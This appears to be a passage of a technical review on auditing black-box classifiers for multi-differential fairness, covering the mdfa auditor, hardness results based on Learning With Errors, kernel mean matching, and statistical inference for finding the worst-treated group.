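The argument also depends on the classifier being a black box. The invented classifier uses the disease label, which the auditor cannot see, and an auditor who knows nothing about a classifier's inputs has to allow for a hidden input like this. If the auditor knew the classifier was a short checklist based on the audited features, the proof would not apply.

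### The equivalence for difference measures

Kearns and colleagues had already proved a similar equivalence for their measure, the weighted gap between a group's rate and the overall rate. In their version, the learning algorithm predicts the outcome Y itself from the attributes that define the groups. If a rule predicts flags better than chance, the people it selects, or those it leaves out, must receive flags at an unusual rate.

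They link auditing to weak agnostic learning, a more modest task. If some rule beats a coin toss by a given margin, a weak learning algorithm must find a rule that beats a coin toss by a smaller margin. The two tasks are equivalent when the classifier gives the outcome to half of the population. In that case, a rule that is right 60% of the time picks out a group with a weighted gap of 0.05. The same result holds for false positive rates if the auditor looks only at people who should not have received the outcome, such as defendants who did not reoffend, and the classifier gives the outcome to half of them.

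The condition matters for the court tool because it flags only 20% of defendants. Predicting that it flags nobody is right 80% of the time. A rule that predicts it flags only the 200 people with S in G, whose flag rate is 30%, is right 78% of the time. An algorithm searching for the most accurate rule would therefore select nobody and miss the mistreated group.

Hsu and colleagues avoid this by comparing only groups of equal size. A group of 200 people unrelated to the flags would match them 77% of the time, so 78% is one percentage point better than chance. Hsu and colleagues prove that this difference is always twice the weighted gap, so the gap here is 0.005. Their auditor searches separately at each of several group sizes and keeps the worst group found. Gitiaux and Rangwala don't need separate searches by size to find the largest gamma, because on balanced data the starting point of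 1 − ρ is the same for groups of every size.

| | Gitiaux and Rangwala | Kearns and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure covered | Gamma, for outcome rates | Weighted gap, for outcome or false positive rates | Weighted gap, for outcome rates |
| Label to predict | SY | Y | Y, among groups of one size |
| Main condition | Balanced data | Classifier gives the relevant outcome to half | Features that vary continuously |
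| Direction proved | Both | Both | From learning to auditing |

These measures can differ widely, as they do in the disguised medical problem. The coin tosses give every group of patients defined by medical features a flag rate of about 50%, so the weighted gap is about zero for all of them, including the group with a treatment ratio of 2.3.

Kearns and colleagues use the equivalence to apply hardness results from learning theory to auditing. They conclude that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit every data set for combinations of yes-or-no attributes, halfspaces or somewhat more flexible scoring rules. This holds for both outcome rates and false positive rates. But the result shows only that some data sets are hard to audit, so more ordinary data could still be easier.

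### What assumptions about the data buy

Hsu and colleagues assumed one of the simplest data distributions, in which the features are independent and all follow the same Gaussian (bell curve) centred at zero. They made no assumption about the classifier.

This is enough for one family of groups, the homogeneous halfspaces. These are halfspaces with a threshold of zero, such as everyone for whom 0.6 × age + 0.8 × income is positive, when both features are measured from their averages. Hsu and colleagues adapted an existing learning algorithm into what they describe as the first polynomial-time approximation scheme for auditing a nontrivial family of this sort. The auditor chooses an error ε, and with high probability the scheme returns a group whose rate differs from the overall rate by at least the largest such difference minus 2ε. If the worst group is ten percentage points from the overall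 rate and ε is 0.01, the scheme finds one that is at least eight points away.

Greater accuracy requires many more cases. With d features, the number of cases needed is roughly d raised to a power that grows as the error ε shrinks, and the running time grows with it. Hsu and colleagues do not give the exact power. If it were 1/ε, doubling the number of features would multiply the cases needed by about 1,000 at an error of 0.1 and by about 10^30 at an error of 0.01. Both audits would count as polynomial time, because the power stays the same as features are added, but the second would need too many cases to run in practice.

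The scheme also leaves out the small groups that multi-differential fairness is mainly meant to protect. Under a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, every homogeneous halfspace contains half of the population, so the 400 defendants in G, a tenth of the total, could never form one. Court records are also far from Gaussian, since most defendants have few previous convictions and a few have dozens. Even if the data started out Gaussian, reweighting it to balance it, as mdfa does, can distort the distribution.

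Hsu and colleagues studied general halfspaces, which can have any threshold and so include small groups. They found that, if a widely used assumption from cryptography is correct, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to find a group whose weighted gap is close to the largest one, or even a small fixed fraction of it. This holds even with Gaussian features. Telling whether an unfair halfspace exists is just as hard as finding one.

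In April 2026, Huang and Juba extended this barrier to homogeneous halfspaces, the same groups that the 2024 scheme audits. The two results are compatible because they concern different levels of accuracy. The scheme's guarantee is for an error that the auditor fixes in advance and keeps as the number of features d grows, while the barrier applies to an error that must shrink as d grows, roughly in line with 1/√(log d) or slightly faster. If an auditor required that accuracy from the scheme, the exponent of d in its running time would increase with d, so the running time would no longer be polynomial.

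The required accuracy tightens slowly as the number of features d grows. Going from a hundred features to a trillion reduces 1/√(log d) by a factor of only about 2.4. The theorems also leave constants unspecified, so an auditor cannot use them to show that a particular search, such as one with 30 features and an error of 0.01, is infeasible.

Both papers state their auditing results for the weighted gap. Combining them with Theorem 3.2 gives a similar barrier for gamma, although neither paper draws this conclusion. Huang and Juba prove that agnostic learning of homogeneous halfspaces is hard under the same conditions. Gitiaux and Rangwala's coin tosses do not change the features, so Gaussian data stay Gaussian. An auditor who could always find nearly the largest gamma in such data could therefore solve the halfspace learning problem.

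### Learning With Errors

The cryptographic assumption concerns a puzzle called Learning With Errors. Someone chooses a secret list of numbers, such as 3 and 5. For each public list, such as 4 and 7, they multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 3 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 47. They divide this by a fixed number, such as 17, and keep only the remainder, 13. Then they add a small random error, such as 1, and publish 14. Given many public lists and their published answers, the solver has to say whether the answers were computed from a secret list or are random numbers.

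School algebra would reveal the secret from a few examples if there were no errors, but every equation is slightly wrong, and combining equations makes the errors grow. Two secret numbers are easy to find by trial and error, but cryptographers believe that finding hundreds is infeasible. One reason is that a fast solution would also give a fast way to approximate the shortest distance between points in a high-dimensional grid, and the fastest known algorithms for that problem take exponential time. Huang and Juba rely on a strong form of this assumption, which rules out even some algorithms that are much slower than polynomial time.

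Nobody has proved the Learning With Errors assumption. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported that the findings do not affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards. The main standards rely on structured variants of Learning With Errors, but the announcement did not assess the assumption itself.

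Huang and Juba connect the puzzle to auditing by turning its answers into a classifier's outcomes. In this setup, everyone has a score calculated from Gaussian features with secret weights. The classifier divides the range of scores into narrow stripes and flags people in every other stripe, with a little random error near the edges. The flags look like coin tosses to an auditor who does not know the weights.

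An auditor who knew the weights could divide the population at a score of zero. The bell curve is highest in the middle, so stripes further from zero contain slightly fewer people. If the first stripe above zero is a flagged one, flags are slightly more common above zero than below it. For stripes a tenth of a standard deviation wide, and ignoring the random error, the rates are about 52% above zero and 48% below. Halving the width of the stripes roughly halves the gap. In the proof, the stripes have to become narrower as the number of features grows, so the hidden violation shrinks too.

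If the published answers were random numbers, the flags would really be coin tosses and every halfspace would have a rate of 50%. An auditor who could reliably tell these two situations apart could solve Learning With Errors. Hsu and colleagues used a similar construction in 2024, but their comparison used two parallel lines, one on each side of a narrow band. At least one of the lines had to miss zero, so their proof did not cover homogeneous halfspaces. Huang and Juba add up the surplus from all the stripes and show that a single line through zero is enough.

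### What a failed search means

These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every classifier, or for every classifier on Gaussian data, but a particular dataset from a court or a bank may still be easy to search. For example, if a tool treats first-time offenders unequally, a simple rule could describe the violation, and an ordinary learning algorithm might well find it. Developers are unlikely to produce a classifier with alternating stripes along a secret direction by accident.

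Kearns and colleagues are optimistic because standard methods such as logistic regression and neural networks often do well on learning problems that are intractable in the worst case. Their equivalence also holds for each data distribution separately, so a method that solves the learning problem on the auditor's data also solves the audit on that data. Hsu and colleagues object that the usual shortcut, using linear regression to search for the best halfspace, offers no guarantee even in principle. Both points are fair, but the auditor generally cannot tell whether a method has solved the learning problem without knowing how well the best rule does.

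A developer who wanted to evade an audit could, in principle, hide a disparity in the stripes and keep the weights private. Cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost any randomly chosen secret, not just for a few unusual ones, and finding the stripes is hard in this way. With Gaussian features and stripes narrow enough to be secure, the hidden gap would be small. For arbitrary data, a fast search might also miss large violations, because Huang and Juba note that even finding a halfspace that does slightly better than guessing is intractable without assumptions about the features.

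If an auditor finds a suspicious group, anyone with fresh cases can therefore use the group's definition to count the outcomes and check the disparity, even if the search method had no guarantee. Finding no group gives the auditor no comparable evidence that none exists. In the court example, a search might end with the rule that selects nobody, at 49% agreement. That would be the right answer if no group were worse off, but it would also be the result if the algorithm had missed the rule for G, at 51%.

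Failing to find a violation is good evidence of fairness only if the search was guaranteed to be thorough. If the auditor allows a few thousand rules for defining groups and checks them all, finding no violation shows that none exists for those rules in those data. Exact optimisation software can do the same for larger sets of rules, although Hsu and colleagues warn that rounding errors and aggressive shortcuts can make commercial solvers wrongly report that no violation exists.

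An auditor can also get a guarantee by testing the data. The approximation scheme depends on the features being Gaussian, which an auditor cannot assume, but Hsu and colleagues point to recent methods for checking the properties that such algorithms need. If the data pass these checks and the scheme finds no significant disparity, the auditor can certify the classifier for homogeneous halfspaces, up to the chosen error. The certificate would not cover smaller groups such as the first-time offenders in G.

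## How the mdfa auditor finds the worst-treated group

Gitiaux and Rangwala built mdfa from ordinary learning algorithms, which often work well in practice but are not guaranteed to find the best rule. The tool first weights the data so that people with and without S have the same mix of audited features. It then trains a learner to predict SY, which produces an unfairness certificate. Finally, it retrains the learner with an increasing penalty until the selected group is about as small as alpha allows.

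### Rebalancing the data

In the ideal weighting, everyone without S counts once, and a person with S and features x counts

w(x) = Pr[S ≠ s | x] / Pr[S = s | x]

times. In the earlier age example, G contained 150 people with S and 50 without S who were under 25, and 50 with S and 150 without S who were older. A young person with S therefore gets a weight of 50/150, or one third, and an older one gets a weight of 3. The 150 young people with S now count as 50 and the 50 older ones as 150, which is the mix among people without S.

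These weights make people with S resemble people without S, who are not reweighted. If a disparity varies within a sub-population, reweighting the people without S instead could give a different ratio.

The auditor has to estimate the probabilities, much as medical researchers estimate a patient's propensity score, the chance that someone with those characteristics receives a treatment. When a probability is small, a small error in the estimate can change the weight a lot, because the auditor divides by that probability. If 1% of people with some profile have S, the correct weight is 99, but an estimate of 2% gives 49 and an estimate of 0.5% gives 199. With many features, even a rough estimate is hard to get, and *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008) recommends estimating the weights directly instead of estimating two distributions and dividing one by the other.

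Exact weights can also be unstable. Suppose a sample has 99 people with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 99. That one person supplies half of the total weight, and by the usual formula a weighted average over all 100 is about as noisy as an ordinary average over four. Gitiaux and Rangwala cite *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010), which points out simple cases in which weighting fails.

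mdfa avoids estimating the probabilities and looks for weights that make the two groups match. The idea comes from kernel mean matching, which Huang, Smola and colleagues introduced in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2006). They wanted to correct training data that differ from the population where people will use the model, such as breast-screening records that contain mostly older women.

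### Maximum mean discrepancy

Matching requires a measure of mismatch. If two groups have different mixes of features, then some score calculated from those features will have a different average in each group. The maximum mean discrepancy is the largest such difference over a permitted set of scores. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(x)] over all functions f in F,

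where P and Q are the two distributions, E is an average and F is the permitted set. F usually contains smooth functions up to a fixed size. Without a limit on size, anyone could make a difference look larger by multiplying f by a thousand.

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two people are and also determines F, so the squared discrepancy can be computed without searching through the functions one by one. It equals the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the sample version of this formula.

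In the age example, let the similarity be 1 for two people in the same age band and 0 otherwise. Before weighting, two random people share an age band with probability 0.625 if they are from the same group and 0.375 if they are from different groups. The squared discrepancy is 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.375, or 0.5. After weighting, all three probabilities in this calculation are 0.625, so the discrepancy is zero.

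Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical.

Kernel mean matching computes a separate weight for each person in the sample. As Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) observed in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, it therefore cannot supply weights for people outside the sample, which leaves no principled way to test its settings on fresh data. mdfa instead trains a small neural network, with four fully connected layers of eight neurons, that takes a person's features and returns a weight. The network can weight anyone, including people the auditor set aside for testing.

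The outputs of the network's last hidden layer also serve as the features φ on which mdfa trains its learner. This design has weaknesses that Gitiaux and Rangwala do not discuss. If mdfa compares the two groups only on the averages of eight outputs, a discrepancy of zero means only that those averages agree, and the groups may still differ in other ways. The network could also shrink the discrepancy by giving everyone nearly the same outputs, although training the learner to predict SY discourages this because that task requires informative features.

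In Gitiaux and Rangwala's formula, mdfa also chooses the weights and features together to minimise the sum of the weighted prediction error, a penalty for complicated rules and the discrepancy. The weights then depend partly on the outcomes, because the network can lower the prediction error by giving more weight to people whose SY is easy to predict. In their description of the software, the network minimises the discrepancy first, which would avoid this.

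### What Lemma 3.3 guarantees

The learned weights will differ somewhat from the ideal ones, and Lemma 3.3 limits how much this can change the result. The learner gives each person a score h(x) and puts people with positive scores in the group. Let h_u be the score after training with the learned weights u, and h_w the score after training with the ideal weights w. Then for every x,

|h_u(x) − h_w(x)| ≤ κ²σ × (√cond(k) / λ) × G(u, w).

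Here G(u, w) is the maximum mean discrepancy between the data weighted by u and the same data weighted by w. Lambda (λ) is the strength of the penalty on complicated rules, sigma (σ) limits how steeply the learner's loss changes with the score, and kappa (κ) comes from a cap on the kernel. The condition number, cond(k), is the largest eigenvalue of the table of similarities between every pair of people, divided by the table's smallest eigenvalue.

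The proof adapts a 2008 analysis by Cortes and colleagues, which showed that learners of this kind are stable, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in any prediction. If the discrepancy is small, the two sets of weights must also be close, and the smallest eigenvalue determines how close. So mdfa lowers the upper bound on the difference between its scores and the ideal ones by reducing the discrepancy.

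That ceiling can be extremely high. For two people with a similarity of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so the condition number is 199. For two people with identical features it is infinite, because the discrepancy does not change when weight moves from one to the other. Court records contain many defendants with the same age and criminal history. An auditor could merge them, but the eight-neuron layer would still be a problem, because a similarity table calculated directly from its eight features has at most eight eigenvalues above zero. With 4,000 distinct defendants, the smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero and the lemma gives no limit. Applying a Gaussian kernel to the eight features would avoid exact zeros, but the smallest eigenvalue would probably still be tiny. The lemma gives a reason to reduce the discrepancy, but it is unlikely to give an auditor a useful number.

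It also concerns scores, while the auditor has to find a group. A very small change in the weights could remove someone with a score just above zero from the group. In their proofs, Gitiaux and Rangwala therefore assign people with scores near zero to the group at random, with a probability that rises with the score.

Kernel mean matching has had mixed results in experiments. Huang and colleagues found that it gave the lowest error in 13 of 23 experiments and always did better than using no weights. It sometimes beat the true weights, because it balances the people in the sample, while true weights balance the population as a whole. But in the 2008 tests by Cortes and colleagues, on nine regression data sets, exact weights reduced the error every time, while kernel mean matching increased it on four. A cruder method, which sorted people into clusters with a decision tree and set the weights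 by counting, reduced the error on all nine.

Theory gives matching some support. Yu and Szepesvári, in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching Under Covariate Shift* (2012), proved error bounds that favour it over a simpler plug-in estimator. However, Lam, Li and Prusty (2019), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, warn that reweighting methods in general have high variance when the two distributions are far apart and the weights are poor. Huang and colleagues had put a figure on the cost of a large difference. Even with perfect weights, their bound on the chance mismatch between the samples grows with

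√(B²/m + 1/m′),

where B is the largest weight and m and m′ are the sizes of the weighted and unweighted samples. With 2,000 people in each sample and a largest weight of 2, this is 0.05. If the largest weight were 10, the auditor would need about 40,000 people in each sample to reach the same figure.

All these studies measured prediction error, so they show only indirectly how well matching works in an audit. An auditor with only a few features might still prefer weights based on counts, which others can easily check.

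### Training the learner

After setting the weights, mdfa trains a standard learner, such as a support vector machine or logistic regression, to predict SY from the audited features. Finding the rule with the fewest errors is the hard problem of agnostic learning, so these methods minimise a convex loss, which can be minimised efficiently and stands in for the error count. The people with positive scores form the sub-population in the certificate.

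The certificate may be hard to put into words. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel can place any defendant inside or outside the group, but it does not produce a rule such as "under 25 with no previous convictions". A decision tree would produce such a rule, which a defendant could quote in court. Gitiaux and Rangwala describe their groups by average features.

A more serious problem is that the learner maximises gamma, which depends on both the severity of the unfair treatment and the size of the group. Gitiaux and Rangwala imagine two groups of equal size, one treated unfairly and the other fairly. Adding the fairly treated group to the certificate doesn't change the learner's accuracy, so the learner may return both groups together. In the court example, the learner's accuracy is likewise the same for G as for the whole population.

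### The Worst Violation Algorithm

The Worst Violation Algorithm breaks such ties by giving more weight to people without S who got the outcome. Their SY is −1, so including them in the group is an error. After t rounds, each of these people has (1 + k) times their original weight, where k = ξt and ξ (xi) is a step size that the auditor chooses. In each round, the algorithm retrains the learner, calculates the treatment ratio in the selected group and checks the group's size. If the group is still large enough, the algorithm increases k by ξ and repeats the process.

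In the court example, the tool flagged 380 people without S, 20 of whom are in G. The penalty changes the weighted agreement with SY as follows.

| Rule | No penalty | Penalty k | k = 0.5 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects nobody | 1,960 | 1,960 + 380k | 2,150 | 3,480 |
| Selects G | 2,040 | 2,040 + 360k | 2,220 | 3,480 |
| Selects everyone | 2,040 | 2,040 | 2,040 | 2,040 |

G is a better choice than the whole population for any penalty above zero. It remains the best of these choices until k reaches 4, when selecting nobody is equally good.

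The algorithm calculates the ratio and the group's size with the original weights, so the penalty affects the search but doesn't inflate the result. To get the ratio, the algorithm divides the weighted number of flagged people with S by the weighted number of flagged people without S, which equals the ratio of the two rates only if the group is balanced. For the earlier unbalanced group of 300 people with S and 100 without, both flagged at 20%, the formula gives 60/20, or 3, instead of 1. An auditor can avoid this error by first dividing the flagged count with S by the weighted number of people with S in the group, and doing the same for those without S.

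### The penalty as a threshold on the ratio

Gitiaux and Rangwala do not work out which people a given penalty removes, but a short calculation shows it. Take people with features x after rebalancing, so that half of the weight belongs to people with S. Let p be the outcome rate for those with S and q the rate for those without. If the learner includes x in the group, it is right about people with S who got the outcome and people without S who did not, with a total weight proportional to p + (1 − q). If it leaves x out, it is right about everyone else, with a weight proportional to (1 − p) + (1 + k)q. A learner that can decide about each x separately therefore includes x when

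p + 1 − q > 1 − p + (1 + k)q, which simplifies to p/q > 1 + k/2.

The penalty thus sets a threshold on the treatment ratio. With no penalty, the learner keeps everyone whose ratio is above 1. The threshold rises to 1.5 at k = 1 and to 3 at k = 4, so G drops out at k = 4. As k rises, the search discards people who face no disparity first, then those who face a mild one, and the worst-treated last.

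The prose in both versions of the paper describes a different penalty, with extra weight on everyone whose S and Y differ. That would include people with S who did not get the outcome. The condition for keeping x would then be

p + 1 − q > (1 + k)(1 − p + q), or p − q > k/(2 + k),

which is a threshold on the difference between the rates. Suppose a tool flags 6% of people with S and 2% of people without S in one district, and 60% and 40% in another. The ratios are 3 and 1.5, but the differences are 4 and 20 percentage points. Under the ratio threshold, the 60% district drops out at k = 1 and the 6% district at k = 4. Under the difference threshold, the 6% district drops out first, at a k of about 0.08, and the 60% district lasts until 0.5. The search would end in the district with the smaller ratio.

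The algorithm listing in *mdfa* and the formula in the paper's appendix both add weight only to people who also have the outcome under audit. The paper's prose differs, probably because it is a loose description, but a programmer who followed it would build a tool that searches for something else.

### Stopping and testing

The listing and the prose also differ on which result to report. In the listing, the loop ends once the share of the population that is in the group and has the outcome falls to alpha or below, and the algorithm returns the ratio from that last round. The prose points to the second-to-last round. In the court example, with alpha at 0.01, the learner selects G while k is below 4 and then selects nobody, so the last round would give 0/0, while the round before it gives the correct ratio of 3. It is safest to keep the last group that meets the alpha condition. The definition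 of multi-differential fairness requires checking the alpha condition for both outcomes, but the loop checks only one, so the auditor should check both.

The auditor chooses alpha. Lowering it allows more groups, so the worst-case violation can only rise or stay the same. To be credible, an auditor should therefore set alpha before seeing the results.

Gitiaux and Rangwala choose the other settings by cross-validation. They set aside 30% of the cases for testing and divide the remaining 70% into five parts. They train mdfa on four parts and look for settings that give a low discrepancy and a low prediction error on the fifth. After training, they calculate the treatment ratio and the group's characteristics on the 30% set aside. They call these checks heuristics, because no auditor has a list of the people whom the classifier treated unfairly.

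Prediction error is an imprecise guide for this purpose. With 4,000 defendants, each of the five parts would have 560 people, about 56 of them in G. On average, the rule for G would classify about 11 more people correctly than a rule that selects nobody, but this lead would vary by about 7 between parts by chance alone. In roughly one part out of 16, selecting nobody would look better.

### Does the search reach the worst group?

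According to Theorem 3.5, with enough cases and rounds, the algorithm will very probably find a group whose log treatment ratio is within a chosen error of the worst-case violation. The theorem assumes that every group the learner can select meets the alpha condition. Its proof also assumes that the learner finds the best rule in every round.

If both assumptions hold and sampling error is ignored, there is a simpler argument than the published proof for expecting the search to succeed. In a balanced group, let P be the number of people with S who got the outcome and Q the number without S who got it. Selecting the group beats selecting nobody when P/Q is above 1 + k/2. As k increases, this threshold passes the second-highest ratio in the collection. Until it reaches the highest, only the worst-treated group still beats selecting nobody, so the learner selects it. The steps in k must be small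 enough for the threshold to land between those two ratios.

However, an ordinary learner such as a support vector machine can also select a group too small to qualify, perhaps only five people. An invented example shows how this can hide the worst qualifying group. Given 4,000 defendants, a learner can use one of three rules to select a group, or select nobody. Alpha is 0.02, so a group needs at least 80 flagged members to qualify. The learner selects the group with the highest positive score, where the score is P − (1 + k/2)Q.

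| Rule | Flagged, with S | Flagged, without S | Ratio | Score at k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 150 | 60 | 2.5 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| No previous convictions | 66 | 22 | 3 | 44 | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| Driving offence | 50 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 |

The learner selects the under-25s until k reaches 2 and the driving offenders after that. The search then stops because only 60 of the driving offenders were flagged. The ratio is 2.5 in the second-to-last round and 5 in the last, but the group in the last round is too small. The correct answer is 3, for defendants with no previous convictions, but the learner doesn't select them at any value of k.

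If each rule is plotted as a point, with Q on the horizontal axis and P on the vertical axis, the learner picks the point that a line with slope 1 + k/2 touches first as it moves down from above. Whatever the value of k, it can therefore pick only points on the upper edge of the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would make around all the points. The line from the driving offenders to the under-25s passes through P = 74 at Q = 22, but defendants with no previous convictions have a P of only 66, so they lie below the edge and the learner cannot pick them.

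A learner that can combine features freely has many more points to choose from, so the gaps along the edge are likely to be small. The risk is greater with simple rules, which are also the ones people can understand. An auditor could avoid this risk by searching for the highest P separately at each number of flagged people, much as Hsu and colleagues search separately at each group size. That would take more computing and require a learner that can hold the number fixed.

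The published proof has problems of its own. It ties the largest gamma to the worst-case violation by the formula

γ = α × (e^δ / (1 + e^δ) − 1/2),

with delta equal to the worst log ratio. This holds if the worst-treated group has exactly the minimum size and also has the largest gamma of any group. In the example with three rules, the formula gives 0.005, but the under-25s have a gamma of about 0.011. If the formula did hold, the worst group would already be among the best answers before any penalty, and the algorithm would only have to break ties. That is the case in the original court example, but an auditor has no reason to expect it in general.

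The theorem's formula for the number of rounds also appears to contain a slip. It includes the factor 4γ − 2ρ + 1, where ρ is the share of people for whom S and Y are equal. For the court tool, γ is 0.005 and ρ is 0.51, so the factor is zero and the search should need no rounds. The proof seems to use ρ as the agreement for the rule that selects nobody, when the correct figure is 1 − ρ. With that correction, the factor becomes 4γ and the formula in the appendix gives k = 4 as the end of the search, which is consistent with the counts.

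The assumption that the learner finds the best rule every time is harder to repair, because the hardness results for agnostic learning apply to every round. *Pre- and Post- Fairness Processing for Black-Box Classifiers* (2022), a dissertation that presents mdfa again, describes it as covering any subset that is "computationally identifiable from a finite sample". Which subsets are identifiable depends on the learner. At any stage of the search, a weak learner may find only a group with a smaller violation, or no group at all. If mdfa returns a balanced group that meets the alpha condition, that group's true log ratio is a lower bound on the worst-case violation.

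## Statistical theory: telling a real violation from chance

The auditor sees only a sample estimate of the true treatment ratio in the group that mdfa returns. In a small group, this estimate can be far from the true ratio. Searching for extreme ratios makes the problem worse, because chance also produces them.

### The largest of many noisy ratios

Suppose a tool's decisions don't depend on S, and it flags eight people in a group of 100 with S and 100 without. Each of the eight is about as likely to have S as not, so the true ratio is 1. The measured ratio is 3 or more whenever at least six of the eight have S. The chance of this is about the same as the chance of getting six or more heads in eight coin tosses, which is 37 in 256, or about 14%.

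An auditor who checks one such group, chosen beforehand, would therefore have about a one-in-seven chance of seeing a threefold disparity that does not exist. If the auditor checks 20 separate groups of this kind and reports the largest ratio, that ratio will be at least 3 in about 95% of audits and at least 7 in about half, even though the tool treats everyone alike.

This is selection bias, sometimes called the winner's curse. The group with the largest measured ratio usually ranks first partly by chance, so its measured ratio tends to be higher than its true one. The same thing happens when the disparities are real. If the true ratio were 2 in all 20 groups, the largest measured ratio would still tend to be well above 2.

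The bias shrinks as the number of flagged people grows. In the court example, the tool flagged 80 people in G, and 60 of them had S. A tool that ignored S would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 groups. Alpha therefore matters for statistical reasons too, because it sets the minimum number of flagged people in a group. In a file of 4,000 cases, that minimum is 80 with an alpha of 0.02 and eight with an alpha of 0.002.

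### What held-out data fixes

Gitiaux and Rangwala hold back 30% of the cases as a test set, which guards against selection bias because mdfa doesn't use those cases to choose the group. If the group stood out only by chance, its ratio in the test set should be close to 1. The test-set ratio is a reasonable estimate for the group mdfa chose, though another group may be worse off.

Estimating the ratio from the test set alone gives a less precise estimate. In the court example, the test set would include about 120 of the 400 people in G, with 18 flags among the 60 with S and six among the 60 without. The usual 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from 1.3 to 7.0. An auditor who had chosen G before seeing any outcomes could use all 400 people, and the interval would run from 1.9 to 4.8.

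When the outcome is rare, the test set may be too small to distinguish a real violation from chance. Gitiaux and Rangwala report flag rates of 6% and 2% in the worst-treated group they found in COMPAS. In a hypothetical test set with 100 group members with S and 100 without, those rates would mean six flags against two, and the interval for their ratio would run from 0.6 to 14.5, which includes 1. For an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is above 1, the auditor would need about 420 group members with S and 420 without in the test set, which would require about 2,800 group members in the full dataset.

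Holding out data also does not settle which group to report, because mdfa may return a different group when a different random split changes its training cases. Gitiaux and Rangwala repeat the procedure over 100 splits and average the results. That average describes what the procedure typically finds, but a defendant needs one group with a fixed definition. The 100 results are not independent, because any two test sets share about 30% of their members, so the spread between splits is not a margin of error for the ratio.

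Averaging ratios also pushes the result up slightly. Suppose every test set has two flagged people with S, and one, two or three without S equally often. The ratios are 2, 1 and 0.67, which average 1.22, even though both groups average two flagged people. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives 1.10. It is simpler to run the search once, write down the rule that defines the group, and test that rule on cases not used in the search.

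### How many cases a search needs

The search also needs enough training cases to find the right group. The number needed depends on how flexible the rules are, which learning theorists measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size, d, of the largest set of people that the rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. Rules of the form "older than t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off selects only the younger of two people. Age ranges have a VC dimension of 2, because no range includes the youngest and oldest of three people without the one in between. Halfspaces have a VC dimension one greater than the number of features.

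Suppose a classifier has a violation of size gamma. According to Gitiaux and Rangwala's Theorem 3.4, mdfa will find a certificate of at least gamma minus ε, with probability 1 − η, if the number of cases is of the order of

(1/ε²) × log(d) × log(1/η).

The standard result for agnostic learning is of the order of

(d + log(1/η)) / ε².

*Noise in Classification* (2020) states that this many cases are sufficient, and *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that no agnostic learner can guarantee success with a smaller order of magnitude. As *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts, picking the rule with the fewest training errors is enough to achieve it. The number of cases needed still grows linearly in d in the easier case where some rule fits every label, for which *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against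 Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a lower bound of order d/ε.

The two formulas diverge quickly. Raising d from 10 to 1,000 triples log(d) but makes d a hundred times larger.

Theorem 3.4 therefore cannot hold as stated. Gitiaux and Rangwala's own Theorem 3.2 turns any agnostic learning problem into an audit by adding a coin toss to each case, without adding cases. If an audit needed only log(d) cases, so would agnostic learning, which contradicts the lower bound.

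The mistake seems to have been made in going from the proof to the theorem. The proof in the appendix uses log|C|, where |C| is the number of permitted sub-populations. Picking out every possible subset of d people requires 2^d sub-populations, so d is at most log₂|C|. The proof's log|C| already corresponds to d, but the theorem takes the logarithm again and uses log(d). Replacing log(d) with d would bring the theorem into line with the standard result. The theorem also omits the proof's factor of 1/α_s², where α_s is the share of people with S. This factor is 4 if half of the population has S and 100 if a tenth does.

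mdfa runs the same way whichever formula is right. What the correction removes is the suggestion that an auditor can search much richer collections of groups with hardly any more data. Linear growth also agrees with Kearns and colleagues' result.

A textbook worst-case calculation gives an idea of the scale. For N rules on balanced data, the auditor can be 95% sure that every rule's measured agreement with SY is within one percentage point of the truth if the number of cases is at least

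ln(2N/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²).

The guarantee requires about 75,000 cases for the 82,000 rules with up to three conditions on 40 features, and about 128,000 for the 3.5 billion rules on 20 features. The court file has only 4,000 cases, and the violation in G raised agreement by only two points. A search might well find G anyway, but this kind of guarantee would not apply.

Estimating the ratio itself takes more data when alpha is small, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many people in the group have the outcome. If alpha is halved, an auditor needs roughly twice as many cases to get the same number of flagged people in the smallest permitted group. The sample size in Theorem 3.5, which concerns the worst ratio, does not depend on alpha.

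### Certifying and flagging many groups

An auditor can calculate margins of error that account for the whole list of groups, instead of testing one group on held-out data. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do this with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data. They define a group's disparity as its average on some measure minus a target, such as its flag rate minus the overall flag rate.

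The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. The auditor then recalculates every group's disparity and records the largest change across groups. After repeating this a few hundred times, the auditor uses the value that the largest change exceeded in only 5% of the repetitions as the margin for all the groups together.

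This gives simultaneous control, meaning that in large samples there is a 95% chance that all the groups' bounds are correct at once. With separate 95% intervals for 48 unrelated groups, there would be a 91% chance that at least one was wrong. Simultaneous bounds let the auditor look through the results, pick out the worst group and still trust its bound, without setting any data aside.

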